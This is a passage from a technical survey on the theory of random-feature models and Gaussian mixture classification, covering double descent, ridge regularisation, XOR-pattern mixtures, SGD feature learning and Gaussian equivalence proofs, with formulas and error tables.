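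On large samples, the maximum-margin classifier does worse than least squares without a ridge penalty. At n = 20.7d its error is still 4.8%, compared with 2.6% for least squares. It depends mainly on the points nearest the boundary, which on this mixture have the most misleading noise. On smaller samples it does better than least squares and avoids the peak in error that least squares has at n = d. Mignacco and colleagues found that the error of logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin error very slowly as the penalty shrinks, so in a real experiment with a small penalty it may still be far from that limit.

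Deng and colleagues obtained double descent by fixing n and varying the number of input coordinates available to the learner. With few coordinates, most of the signal is missing. Adding coordinates increases the signal but also the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with n = 200 and d = 600, the error fell, then rose towards the separability threshold and fell again beyond it, as the theory predicted.

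When every coordinate contributed equally to the signal, the error was lowest beyond the threshold at all three signal strengths tested. With a total signal of s = 4 and d = 3n, the threshold lies at about 0.37n coordinates. If the first coordinates contain most of the signal, the error can rise again as the learner adds nearly useless coordinates.

Both regularisation and the order of the coordinates affect the shape of the curve. When the signal is spread evenly, for instance, s and d in the strong-ridge formula grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, and the error falls steadily without a peak.

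### Mixtures with any means and covariances

Random features of a Gaussian mixture do not have round noise, because features with similar weight vectors are correlated. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Bruno Loureiro and colleagues removed the restriction to round noise by proving error formulas for any fixed number of Gaussian classes with arbitrary means and covariances. The formulas cover a wide range of convex losses and penalties.

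For two classes, the formulas describe the model's score on a new input from each class by a Gaussian with some mean and variance. A further number V for each class measures how strongly a training point influences its own score. If the model would give a point the score ω when trained without it, then including it changes this score to the value z that minimises

ℓ(y, z) + (z − ω)²/(2V).

With the square loss ½(y − z)², the result is z = (ω + Vy)/(1 + V), which lies between the old score ω and the label y. The equations add up these changes in score over all training points and combine them with the penalty to find the distribution of the weights. The weights determine the scores, so one repeats the calculation until the means, variances and values of V stop changing. The theorem assumes that the equations have exactly one solution.

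An infinite ridge is optimal for the symmetric mixture, but it may not be when the classes have unequal covariances, even if they are equal in size. Loureiro and colleagues considered two round clouds with noise variances of 1/10 and 1/100 and found that the best ridge was finite and depended on n/d.

They also studied mixtures in which only a tenth of the entries of μ are nonzero. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, did much better than a ridge penalty when the informative coordinates were no noisier than the rest. When the informative coordinates were noisier, the two penalties did about equally well.

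To test the formulas on images, they measured the mean and covariance of each class and inserted them. The tasks were to tell odd from even digits in MNIST and clothes from accessories in Fashion-MNIST. The predicted and measured errors of logistic regression agreed well, even though each class pooled several kinds of image and cannot be a single Gaussian cloud. The agreement was also good after the images passed through random features with the erf activation, for several ratios of features to input dimensions. These comparisons used one ridge parameter per dataset, so they are a stronger test of how the error depends on sample size than of how it depends on regularisation.

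For the two-class mixture, one can calculate the feature means and covariances instead of measuring them. Let the classes have equal size, means ±m and a common covariance Σ. For the square loss, the general equations then reduce to

error = Q(mᵀAm · √(1 − D)/√(mᵀAΣAm + D)),

with A = (Σ + κI)⁻¹ and D = tr(ΣAΣA)/n. The effective ridge κ solves κ = λ + (κ/n) tr(ΣA), where λ is the ridge parameter for squared errors averaged over the samples. Setting Σ = I recovers the least-squares formula above, because D then equals p²/(nd).

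The noisy linear substitute supplies the other ingredients. If W is the N × d matrix whose rows are the random weight vectors, the centred features have

m = μ₁Wμ and Σ = μ₁²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I.

The number of features enters through W, the activation through μ₁ and μ⋆, and the signal through μ.

### Random features with a strong ridge

A strong ridge allows a direct calculation that needs no self-consistent equations. In the ridge formula, (K + λI)⁻¹ is then close to I/λ, so the model compares a new input with the average of the labelled training features. Subtract each feature's mean first, which removes μ₀. A centred feature vector is then

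φ(x) = μ₁Wx + μ⋆z,

where z is a vector of N independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each input. The calculation takes four steps.

1. The average of yⱼφ(xⱼ) over the training set is a = μ₁Wu + μ⋆ζ. Here u is the average of the labelled inputs, which satisfies u·μ ≈ s and ‖u‖² ≈ s + d/n. The vector ζ is the average of the labelled z vectors, and ‖ζ‖² ≈ N/n.

2. For a new input from the positive class, the score a·φ(x) has mean μ₁²uᵀWᵀWμ. On average WᵀW equals N/d times the identity, so this mean is μ₁²(N/d)s. For the negative class it has the opposite sign.

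3. The new input's noise gives the score a variance of μ₁²‖Wᵀa‖² + μ⋆²‖a‖². The two squared lengths are

   ‖a‖² ≈ μ₁²(N/d)(s + d/n) + μ⋆²N/n,

   ‖Wᵀa‖² ≈ μ₁²(N/d)²(1 + d/N)(s + d/n) + μ⋆²N/n.

   The factor 1 + d/N appears because the eigenvalues of WᵀW spread around their average, and the spread is larger for narrow models.

4. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels the common factor μ₁²N/d.

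With r = μ⋆²/μ₁², the result is

error = Q(s/√v), where v = (s + d/n)(1 + (1 + r)d/N) + r(1 + r)d²/(Nn).

(In the regression formulas, r stood for the recovered share of the target, which is called c below.)

As N grows, v tends to s + d/n, so a very wide model has the same error as the simple average of raw inputs. For ReLU, r is about 0.363. The table gives the errors for n = 2d at three signal strengths.

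| Number of features | s = 1 | s = 4 | s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = d | 30.4% | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| N = 10d | 22.3% | 3.9% | 0.31% |
| very large | 20.7% | 3.0% | 0.18% |

A narrow first layer increases the error by a larger factor when the signal is strong. The model with N = d makes about 17 times as many errors as a very wide one at s = 9, but only 1.5 times as many at s = 1.

More samples cannot make up for a lack of features. For s = 4 and N = d, letting n go to infinity lowers the strong-ridge error only from 11.3% to 9.7%. Even the best linear classifier on these features, with the class means and covariance known, has an error of 6.9%.

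If μ₁ = 0, as it is for the activation |t|, the class means ±μ₁Wμ vanish and the error is 50%. If μ₁ is small but nonzero, r is large but finite, and enough features can compensate for it. With r = 10, s = 4 and n = 2d, the error falls from 15% at N = 10d to 4.5% at N = 100d.

### Why a weak ridge brings back the peak

Suppose now that the ridge vanishes and N < n. Invertible linear changes of the features have no effect on the predictions of least squares. Only the distance between the class means matters, measured in units of the features' own noise. Its square is 4cs, where c solves

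rc = (1 − c)(N/d − c).

This is the share of a linear target that N features can express. Random features thus behave like raw inputs of dimension N with signal strength cs:

error = Q(√(1 − N/n) · cs/√(cs + N/n)).

For N > n, replace N/d by n/d in the equation for c. The general formula for a shared covariance then gives

error = Q(cs/√(c²(s + d/n)/(1 − c²d/n) + (1 + cs)·n/(N − n))).

Both expressions reach 50%, the error of random guessing, at N = n, whereas the regression error becomes infinite there. The cause is the same as in regression, where the fraction n/(N − n) also appeared. The huge output weights near the threshold increase the noise in the score without increasing the gap between the classes.

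The next table shows the whole curve for ReLU with s = 4 and n = 2d. The middle column uses the ridge parameter that minimises the error at each width.

| N/n | Vanishing ridge | Best ridge | Strong ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18.3% | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 17.1% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| very large | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

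At finite width, a very strong ridge gives a slightly higher error than the best ridge. The random first layer makes the features noisier in some directions than in others, and a moderate ridge allows the model to correct for this. The difference in error disappears as the layer widens. Using no ridge is far worse than using one that is a little too strong. At N = n, the error is 50% with no ridge and 7.5% with a strong one.

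The position of the peak depends on the loss. Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, calculated errors for general convex losses, assuming that the noisy linear substitute is valid. With a weak ridge, the square loss gave a peak at N = n in their regression example. In a classification example with logistic loss and sign features, the peak was near N = 0.4n. Separating the two classes, which is all logistic regression requires, takes fewer features than matching every label exactly. Their inputs came from a single Gaussian and their labels were the sign of a linear function, so the 0.4 ratio does not apply to the mixture. A stronger class signal makes the data easier to separate and should move the peak to smaller widths.

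The best activation depends on the ridge as well. The following errors are again for s = 4 and n = 2d.

| Activation | r | Strong ridge, N = d | Strong ridge, N = 10d | Vanishing ridge, very wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 0 | 9.1% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| erf | 0.095 | 9.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| ReLU | 0.363 | 11.3% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| sign | 0.571 | 12.4% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

With a strong ridge, the nonlinear part of the activation only adds noise, so the identity activation does best. In a very wide model without a ridge, the nonlinear part provides the missing regularisation, and the ranking of activations reverses.

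### Relation to the regression formula

One can calculate the regression signal-to-noise ratio ρ for the mixture by treating the label y as the target. The inputs satisfy E[yx] = μ and E[xxᵀ] = I + μμᵀ, so the best linear predictor of y is

β·x with β = (I + μμᵀ)⁻¹μ = μ/(1 + s).

Its variance is s/(1 + s). The label has variance 1, which leaves 1/(1 + s) for the remainder, and the ratio of the two is

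ρ = s.

Mei and Montanari's sphere formula gives wrong results for the mixture when ρ is set to s. For s = 4, ρ exceeds the critical value of 2.75 for ReLU, so under the formula a vanishing ridge is optimal for a very wide model. On the mixture with n = 2d, however, the squared error is lowest at about λ = 0.25. The share of misclassified inputs keeps falling as the ridge grows, from 5.7% at λ = 0 to 4.0% at λ = 0.25 and 3.0% in the limit. The formula also overestimates the squared error at λ = 0, giving 0.34 when the actual value on the mixture is 0.29.

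The formula fails partly because it assumes that the inputs have the same variance in every direction. On the mixture, the variance along μ is 1 + s, which at s = 4 is five times the variance in any direction perpendicular to μ. The target depends on μ·x, so the higher variance along μ makes it easier to learn. The remainder y − β·x is also not independent noise, because its size depends on μ·x. Finally, classification depends only on the direction of the weights. A strong ridge shrinks the predictions towards zero, which increases the squared error but leaves their signs unchanged.

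Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) examined the first of these problems more generally in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, using mixtures whose labels depend on a linear function of the input instead of on the class. If that function is uncorrelated with the class means and all classes have the same covariance, the errors are the same as for a single Gaussian under mild symmetry conditions. Even a small correlation with the means breaks this equivalence. In the two-class mixture, the best linear predictor points along μ, so the correlation is as large as possible.

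## Classes that no straight line separates, 2019 to 2023

The best classifier for the two-class mixture is linear, so random features only have to preserve one direction of the input. The task is harder when each class is symmetric about the origin, because every linear rule through the origin is wrong half the time and the classifier needs nonlinear features.

### Two clouds with the same centre

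Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, studied two Gaussian classes with mean zero and covariances Σ − Δ and Σ + Δ. The eigenvalues of Δ are of order 1/√d. If they were all much larger, the classes would be trivial to tell apart, and if they were much smaller, no classifier could succeed.

The study compares three ways to train a two-layer network with N units and a quadratic activation. The first trains only the output weights, which is the random-feature model. The second trains a linearised network with the features σ′(w·x)x, which has Nd adjustable weights. The third trains all the network's weights. The number of samples is infinite, so any differences come from which functions each model can represent. The error is the mean squared difference between output and label, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of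 1.

For Σ = I, let T be the trace of Δ, F the sum of its squared eigenvalues and t = T²/(dF). The limiting errors are

random features: 1/(1 + T²N/(2d(N + d))),

linearised network: 1/(1 + κF/2),

fully trained network: 1/(1 + F_N/2).

F_N is the sum of the N largest squared eigenvalues. For N < d, κ = 1 − (1 − N/d)²(1 − t) − (1 − N/d)t, and for N ≥ d, κ = 1. (The paper's side-by-side comparison has 2N + d where its own theorem gives N + d.)

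In the experiments, d was 450 and N ranged from 45 to 4,500. Δ was diagonal, with entries drawn from 1/√d, 1.5/√d and 2/√d. The formulas give these errors:

| N/d | Random features | Linearised network | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| very large | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The fully trained network aligns its units with the directions in which the classes differ most. The linearised network can only use the subspace its random weights span, which is the whole space once N reaches d. Ghorbani and colleagues expect full training to keep an advantage beyond N = d on higher-order polynomial targets.

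Random features come close to the other two models at large width only because one class in this example has more total variance than the other. All the entries of Δ are positive, and t is 0.93. For every random w, the average of (w·x)² is close to 1 − T/d in one class and 1 + T/d in the other, so the features distinguish the classes only through the length of x. If half the entries of Δ were negative and T were zero, the random-feature error would be 1 at every width, while the other two models could still reach 0.45 with N = d. Drawing the weights from a distribution that favours the right directions can improve the result, but the model is supposed to learn those directions.

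The last column gives the lowest error that a quadratic network can reach. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds this optimum in a related regression problem. They expect the same for the mixture but have not proved it. This error is still above the lowest possible error, because the best prediction of the label is a saturating function of a quadratic score, which a sum of squares cannot produce.

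### Four clouds in an XOR pattern

Refinetti and colleagues studied classes that differ in only two directions. The positive class consists of two clouds centred at u and −u, and the negative class of two clouds centred at v and −v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The noise has variance σ² in every direction, so the signal strength is s = 1/σ². In the rest of this section, σ is the noise level and ψ is the activation function. The pattern is a Gaussian version of XOR, the "exclusive or" function, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous as a problem a single-layer network cannot solve.

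The best rule assigns each input the label of the nearest centre. Its error is

½(1 − erf(1/(2σ))²),

which is 0.16% at σ² = 0.05.

A straight line that separates one of the four clouds from the rest misclassifies only the other cloud of the same class, so at low noise a linear rule with a threshold can have an error of about 25%. Training with a convex loss does not find this rule, because the inputs x and −x are equally likely within each class and the weights β and −β therefore have the same average loss. By convexity, β = 0 does at least as well. Linear regression on the raw inputs therefore learns nothing even with unlimited data, and the question is whether random features change this.

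### Why random features preserve the pattern

Consider a cloud with centre m. For w with entries of variance 1/d, the input to the activation function is w·m plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The shift w·m is only of order 1/√d. After averaging over the noise, the activation is a smooth function, and over such a small shift it is almost a straight line. Refinetti and colleagues obtain, to leading order,

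mean of feature i = a + (b/σ) wᵢ·m,

covariance of features i and j = b² wᵢ·wⱼ for i ≠ j, and c² − a² for i = j,

with a = E[ψ(σG)], b = E[Gψ(σG)] and c² = E[ψ(σG)²]. The covariance is the same for all four clouds. The means are a linear function of the original centres, so the midpoint of the two positive centres is still the midpoint of the two negative ones. The features therefore form another XOR pattern, in N dimensions instead of d, and linear regression fails on it for the same reason as before.

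At finite d, a small nonlinear effect remains. The next term in the mean of feature i is

½E[ψ″(σG)] (wᵢ·m)²,

which is the same for m and −m but differs between u and v. It therefore separates the classes, but only by an amount of order 1/d in each feature. Adding up the squared differences over N features and dividing by the noise variance gives a quantity proportional to N/(d²σ⁴). With ReLU, unlimited samples and N much larger than d but much smaller than d², the result is

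error ≈ Q(0.66√N/(dσ²)).

This formula explains a result from Refinetti and colleagues, who calculated the error for many values of σ, N/d and d and found that all the curves collapsed onto one when plotted against σ√d/N^¼. They collapse because the argument of Q is proportional to the inverse square of this variable. At a fixed noise level, the model needs on the order of d² features to do well, and if N is only proportional to d, the error tends to 50% as d grows.

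When the noise is low, the error approaches 50% slowly as d grows. At σ² = 0.05 and N = 2d, the linear part of the features adds further noise, and the same calculation then gives an error of about 32% for d = 1,000 and 44% for d = 10,000.

### Low, high and mixed signal

Refinetti and colleagues compared random features with a trained network in three regimes, with σ² = 0.05 and N = 2d throughout. The simulations used d = 1,000, and the calculations for random features used d = 10,000.

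- With a low signal, the centres stay at a distance of order 1 from the origin as d grows. The trained network came close to the best possible error at every d, while the error of random features moved towards 50% as d increased.
- With a high signal, the centres move away from the origin in proportion to √d. The shift w·m is then of order 1, so the activation bends the pattern and a plane can separate the classes in feature space. Both models reach zero error in the limit.
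- With a mixed signal, each centre has one coordinate of order √d and one of order 1. The large coordinate makes the classes partly separable, but clouds with opposite labels stay close together. The error of random features settles between zero and 50% and does not change with d. The trained network does better.

The formula for the low regime also indicates that, with N proportional to d, random features begin to work only when the distance of the centres from the origin grows like σd^¼. The best rule works with a far weaker signal, because its error depends only on the ratio of that distance to σ.

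### Why detecting covariance is not enough

Very wide random-feature models are kernel methods, and some kernels, including those of covariance-oriented activations, detect differences in covariance very well. In Liao and Couillet's example, one such kernel perfectly separated two classes with equal means. The XOR classes also have equal means and different second moments, which suggests that the same kernels could separate them.

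The second moments are σ²I + uuᵀ for the positive class and σ²I + vvᵀ for the negative class. Their difference, uuᵀ − vvᵀ, has one eigenvalue of 1, one of −1 and d − 2 of zero. Its trace is zero, so both classes have the same total variance and the length of an input carries no information about its label. This removes the cue that random features relied on in the problem of Ghorbani and colleagues. (Their theorem does not formally cover XOR, because it requires all eigenvalues of the difference to be of order 1/√d.)

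The other possible cue is the shape of the covariance. A kernel detects it through the squared inner product (x·x′)²/d², whose average differs between same-class and different-class pairs. The size of this gap depends on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the difference between the class covariances. This sum grew in proportion to d in Liao and Couillet's example, but for XOR it is 2 at any d, so each entry of the kernel matrix contains a class signal of order 1/d². Over n samples these signals add up to an eigenvalue of order n/d², which vanishes when n is proportional to d, while the noise contributes eigenvalues of order 1. Even a kernel with a suitable shape therefore needs on the order of d² samples.

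The failure also occurs when the trace is not zero. Refinetti and colleagues also studied three clouds, with the positive class at the origin and the negative class split between two opposite centres. The total variances of the classes then differ by an amount of order 1, but the squared length of an input fluctuates by order √d. Random features again do no better than guessing in the low-signal limit.

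### How many samples a kernel needs in practice

Refinetti and colleagues calculated the error of random features only for n much larger than N. To cover other cases, they cited earlier work in which the smaller of n and N limits performance, and replaced the scaling variable by

σ√d/min(n, N)^¼.

This gives the right power of d, since both n and N have to grow like d² at a fixed noise level. The dependence on σ is doubtful when the number of samples is the limiting factor. With the kernel (x·x′)², a strong ridge penalty and equally many training inputs from each class, the classifier's score is proportional to the average of yⱼ(x·xⱼ)² over the training set. The mean score is ½ for one class and −½ for the other, and the noise from the training set has a standard deviation of about √2σ⁴d/√n. The required number of samples is therefore proportional to σ⁸d², while the variable above implies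 σ⁴d².

At low noise (σ² = 0.05) and with only n = d samples, the error of this kernel is about 2% at d = 1,000 and 12% at d = 10,000, and it reaches 44% only at d = 1 million. Kernels do fail on XOR in the limit, but that result is a poor guide to a problem with low noise and a thousand dimensions. In the simulations at that size, random features were limited mainly by their number, N = 2d.

### The trained network

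Refinetti and colleagues trained a network with only a few ReLU units, using SGD on the squared error with a new sample at every step. Four units are enough to approach the best possible error. Each unit's weight vector turns towards one of the four centres, and its output weight takes the sign of that centre's class.

As d goes to infinity, a closed set of differential equations describes this process by tracking the output weights and the overlaps of the weight vectors with the centres and with one another. For four units there are 26 equations, and the symmetry of the XOR pattern reduces the search for their final state to four unknowns. The predictions agreed well with a single training run at d = 1,000. Weight decay only increased the test error. Adding units did not lower the final error, but in sets of 20 runs at d = 800 it made training more likely to reach the good solution.

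This comparison favours the network in two ways. First, the calculation lets n/d go to infinity after d, so the network is trained on as large a multiple of d samples as it needs. In one run with d = 1,000, eight units and very low noise (σ = 0.05), the weights were best aligned with the centres after about 300d, or 300,000, samples, which is not far below d² = 1 million. The quadratic kernel above needs far fewer samples at this noise level, so the run does not demonstrate an advantage in sample size for the network. The network does have one for large enough d, because its sample requirement grows more slowly with d.

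The second is the starting point. Random weight vectors have overlaps of order 1/√d with the centres, and these vanish as d grows. By symmetry, the average update does not move a network with exactly zero overlap towards any centre, so the equations would predict that it never learns. Refinetti and colleagues therefore started the equations from nonzero overlaps. This leaves out the search phase, in which the network must find the two relevant directions among d. The number of samples this phase takes determines whether training needs fewer samples than a kernel.

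### How often a small network succeeds

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, analysed SGD on the XOR mixture, starting from random Gaussian weights. They used the logistic loss with a small weight penalty, a new sample at every step and a step size of order 1/d. To make the equations tractable, they first took d to infinity and then let the noise go to zero.

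With four ReLU units, training reaches an optimal classifier with probability only 3/32. In the low-noise limit, each unit keeps the sign of its initial output weight and moves towards one of the two centres of the corresponding class. The sign of its small initial overlap determines which one. Success requires two positive and two negative output weights, which has probability 3/8. The two units of each sign must then move towards opposite centres, which has probability 1/2 for each pair. Otherwise, at least one centre has no unit moving towards it, and training settles at a classifier with a substantial error. This classifier is unstable, but training takes much longer to leave it than to reach it.

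With K units, the probability of success is the chance that all four centres receive at least one unit. The formula of Ben Arous and colleagues simplifies to

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K,

which is 78% for ten units and 98.7% for twenty. This fits the earlier observation that additional units help a run to succeed without improving the best result. The same difficulty arises on the ordinary two-class mixture, where a linear rule would be enough. There, a network with two ReLU units has a probability of 1/2 of settling at a classifier that gets half of the inputs wrong.

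In 500 simulated runs with d = 500, the share of successful runs on XOR matched 3/32, but the theory does not give the length of the search phase. At any positive noise level, an overlap that starts at zero stays at zero in the limiting equations. Ben Arous and colleagues avoid this by treating each initial overlap as infinitesimally positive or negative, and without noise even an infinitesimal overlap starts to grow at once. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) extends this type of analysis beyond Gaussian noise and includes XOR mixtures among its examples.

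### The length of the search

In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved a bound that includes the search phase. The inputs are vectors of d independent random signs, and the label is −x₁x₂. This is again an XOR pattern, with four centres of length √2 in the first two coordinates and noise of variance 1 in all the others. A ReLU network starts from small random weights, and SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss with a fresh batch of samples at each step. For suitable settings, the test loss goes to zero when the total number of samples is d times a power of log d. Earlier work showed that the lazy-training kernel needs on the order of d² samples for the same task.

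The search succeeds because small overlaps grow exponentially. Consider two inputs with the same noise ξ and opposite centres z and −z. They have the same label, so early in training their pulls on a ReLU unit's weights along z cancel if the unit is on for both, and neither has any effect if it is off for both. A net pull along z remains only when |w·z| exceeds |w·ξ|, so that the unit is on for exactly one of them. This happens with probability about √(2/π)|w·z|/‖w‖, so the pull towards a centre is proportional to the existing overlap. If the output weight and the weight vector have the same size, the overlap with the right pair of centres grows at a rate of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4 per unit of training time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The overlap with the wrong pair shrinks at the same rate.

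The overlap grows by a factor of √d in a time of about 1.25 ln d, or roughly 9 for d = 1,000 and 17 for d = 1 million. These figures are approximate because the growth rate changes once the overlap is no longer small. The time grows logarithmically with d, so the search adds a logarithmic factor to the number of samples instead of another factor of d.

In the second phase, the units that have aligned with a centre come to dominate the output. Their first-layer and output weights speed up each other's growth, so these units outgrow those that are still mostly noise. The cloud that the network classifies least confidently produces the largest gradients, which evens out the network's confidence across the four clouds. Glasgow needed to train both layers together to control this phase.

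The proof does not cover the Gaussian mixture of Refinetti and colleagues. Glasgow expects the analysis of the first phase to extend to Gaussian inputs, but knows of no direct extension of the second, because a strong imbalance between the clouds could make the weights grow in the wrong direction. The theorem also requires every batch to consist of new samples, numbering at least d times a power of log d, so it does not cover SGD with one sample per step or repeated passes over a fixed training set, which are common in practice.

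## When data can be replaced by Gaussians, 2020 to 2026

The error formulas for random features on the two-class mixture rely on replacing the nonlinear features with linear ones plus Gaussian noise. Mei and Montanari had proved that this works for ridge regression with inputs on a sphere. For other losses and for clustered data, it began as a conjecture that agreed with simulations.

Later work studied two replacements. In *single-Gaussian equivalence*, one Gaussian with a matching covariance replaces all the data without changing the model's limiting errors. In *mixture equivalence*, a separate Gaussian with the same mean and covariance replaces each class. The results below are for the proportional limit, since simple versions of equivalence can fail once n grows like d².

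### The proof for random features

Ridge regression has an explicit solution that random matrix theory can analyse. Logistic regression has none, and its errors are not simple functions of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the feature matrix. Hu and Lu found a proof that avoids solving the training problem. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the label is a function of β·x for a fixed unit vector β. They assume:

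- a loss that is convex and smooth in the prediction, which includes the square and logistic losses but not the hinge loss
- a strongly convex penalty, such as a ridge penalty with a fixed λ > 0
- an odd activation whose first three derivatives are bounded, such as erf or tanh
- independent Gaussian weights in the first layer.

Under these conditions, the minimum of the training objective, divided by N, has the same limit for the nonlinear features and the noisy linear ones. Simulations also agreed for ReLU, which is neither odd nor smooth, and Hu and Lu expect the result to hold for more general activations.

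The proof replaces the feature vectors of the training samples one at a time, a technique that goes back to Lindeberg's work on the central limit theorem. After k steps, the first k samples have the substitute features and the others have the nonlinear ones. Because there are n steps, the change at each step has to be much smaller than 1/n. Hu and Lu bound the expected change at each step by N^(−3/2), up to powers of log N, so the total change is at most about N^(−1/2).

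To measure the effect of one swap, they compare both versions with a model trained without that sample. Putting the sample back raises the minimum of the objective by approximately

min over z of ℓ(y, z) + (z − ω)²/(2V),

an expression that also appears in the general formulas for Gaussian mixtures. Here ω is the score that the model gives the sample when trained without it, and V is almost the same for both kinds of features. The swap therefore matters only through the joint distribution of ω and β·x, since β·x determines the label.

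The score ω is a weighted sum of N features, whose weights do not depend on the sample. Hu and Lu show that ω and β·x are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with the same covariance for both kinds of features. The features of one input depend only weakly on each other because the random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. The argument would still fail if a few large output weights dominated the sum. This is easy to rule out when the output weight vector has a random direction, but here training determines the direction. Hu and Lu therefore prove that, when a typical output weight is of order 1, the largest is very unlikely to exceed a certain power of log N.

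When the score of a new input is jointly Gaussian with β·x, the test error depends only on the variance of the score and its covariance with β·x. To compare test errors, Hu and Lu add small multiples of these two quantities to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to each multiplier, at zero, equals the corresponding quantity for the trained model. If the minima with and without the Gaussian replacement agree for all small multipliers, then so do their derivatives at zero, and hence the test errors. This requires the limiting minimum to be differentiable at zero, which Hu and Lu assume.

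### Deeper random features

Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, study networks with several random layers, in which training adjusts only the output weights. Each layer again behaves like a linear map plus noise. The covariance Ωₗ of the features at layer l is approximately

Ωₗ = bₗ² WₗΩₗ₋₁Wₗᵀ + cₗ² I,

where Wₗ contains the random weights, bₗ is the average slope of the activation and cₗ² is the variance of its nonlinear remainder.

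Single-Gaussian equivalence has been proved for ridge regression when the target is a noisy linear function of the learner's last-layer features. This case is narrow because the learner already has the target's hidden layers. For other targets and convex losses, the equivalence was conjectured, and the conjecture matched simulations with d = 1,000 and two hidden layers.

With little regularisation, the test error of these models can peak twice as the number of samples n grows, once at n = d, the dimension of the linear signal, and again at n = N, the dimension of the noise. Schröder and colleagues varied the depth from one to six hidden layers of width 4d. With tanh activations, greater depth lowered the peak at n = N and raised the one at n = d. With a linear activation clipped at large values, greater depth had the opposite effect.

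In November 2026, Kanazawa proved in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* that complex-valued features and a Gaussian substitute have the same limiting eigenvalue distribution. This result does not extend to test errors.

### One Gaussian for clustered data

Single-Gaussian equivalence fails for the two-class mixture itself. In the running example with s = 4, replacing the inputs with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and total covariance, I + μμᵀ, raises the lowest possible error rate from 2.3% to 6.1%, even though the label probabilities given x are unchanged. The error rises because the mixture has few points near the boundary between its clouds, whereas the single Gaussian is densest there.

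Pesce and colleagues found that a single Gaussian can replace clusters with equal covariances if the target depends on a linear function of the input that is uncorrelated with the cluster means. When they are correlated, their formula for ridge regression gives the size of the discrepancy.

Suppose the target is β·x plus noise of variance Δ. Split β into a part β∥ along μ and a part β⊥ perpendicular to it, and let η = p/d, where p is the effective number of parameters. The mean squared error on new noisy labels simplifies to

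(Δ + (1 − η)²(‖β⊥‖² + ‖β∥‖²(1 + s)/(1 + ηs)²)) / (1 − η²d/n).

Setting s = 0 gives the error for a single Gaussian with covariance I, which is also the covariance of each cloud. With s = 4, n = 2d, η = 0.75, a unit vector β and no label noise, the error is 0.087 if β is perpendicular to μ, the same as for the single Gaussian, but 0.027 if β points along μ. As the ridge vanishes with n > d, η tends to 1 and the difference disappears.

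In this regression problem, the mismatch comes from the choice of covariance. A single Gaussian with the total covariance I + μμᵀ also gives 0.027, because the limiting error of ridge regression on a noisy linear target depends on these inputs only through their second moments. Matching the total covariance does not work for class labels, as the 6.1% error shows.

The equivalence also fails when clusters have very different covariances. Suppose two clusters of equal size are both centred at zero, one with noise variance 0.1 and the other with 1.9. With n = 2d, a linear target and no ridge, the test error of least squares is 3.3Δ. For a single Gaussian with the average variance of 1, it is 2Δ.

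The training error is Δ/2 in both cases. Pesce and colleagues prove the general formula Δ(1 − d/n) for Gaussian mixtures. The formula also holds for any n > d inputs that span all d dimensions, because least squares removes exactly the part of the label noise that lies in a d-dimensional subspace. Matching this training error is therefore not evidence that the inputs resemble Gaussians.

### One Gaussian per class

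Mixture equivalence preserves the clusters, so it can hold where a single Gaussian fails. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020) proved a version of it for kernel matrices in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as…*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a Gaussian noise vector into an image, and a second network can turn the image into a list of features. The usual layers of both networks are Lipschitz functions, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor.

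A Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector is *concentrated*, meaning that any real-valued Lipschitz function of the result stays close to its mean, with a typical deviation that does not grow with the dimension. For a mixture of concentrated classes, Seddik and colleagues found a deterministic equivalent for the resolvent of the matrix of inner products. It depends only on the mean and covariance of each class, so in the limit the matrix has the same eigenvalues, and the same class information in its leading eigenvectors, as for a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. The proof requires the networks' Lipschitz constants to stay bounded as the networks grow. Some GANs help ensure this by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix during training.

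The inner products between training inputs determine how a least-squares classifier fits its labels. The test error also depends on the distribution of the scores of new inputs, which the theorem does not cover.

In *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) prove mixture equivalence for training and test errors. Their main assumption is a central limit theorem within each cluster, meaning that an input's score is approximately Gaussian for every weight vector that training might choose. Given this and some regularity conditions, the training error has the same limit as on the matching Gaussian mixture, even if the loss is not convex. The test error also has the same limit under a differentiability condition like that of Hu and Lu. A label may depend on the cluster in any way, so several clusters can share one label.

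For random features of a Gaussian mixture, Dandi and colleagues prove the central limit theorem instead of assuming it. A cloud with centre m shifts the input of feature i by wᵢ·m. They treat this shift as part of the activation, which becomes σ(t + wᵢ·m) for that feature and cloud. The inputs in each cloud are then centred Gaussians with a slightly different activation for each feature, and earlier central limit theorems still apply. This rigorously justifies the random-feature formulas that Refinetti and colleagues had used. The result requires a limit on the size of individual output weights and a smooth activation with mean zero, which rules out ReLU.

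### When the informative direction is not Gaussian

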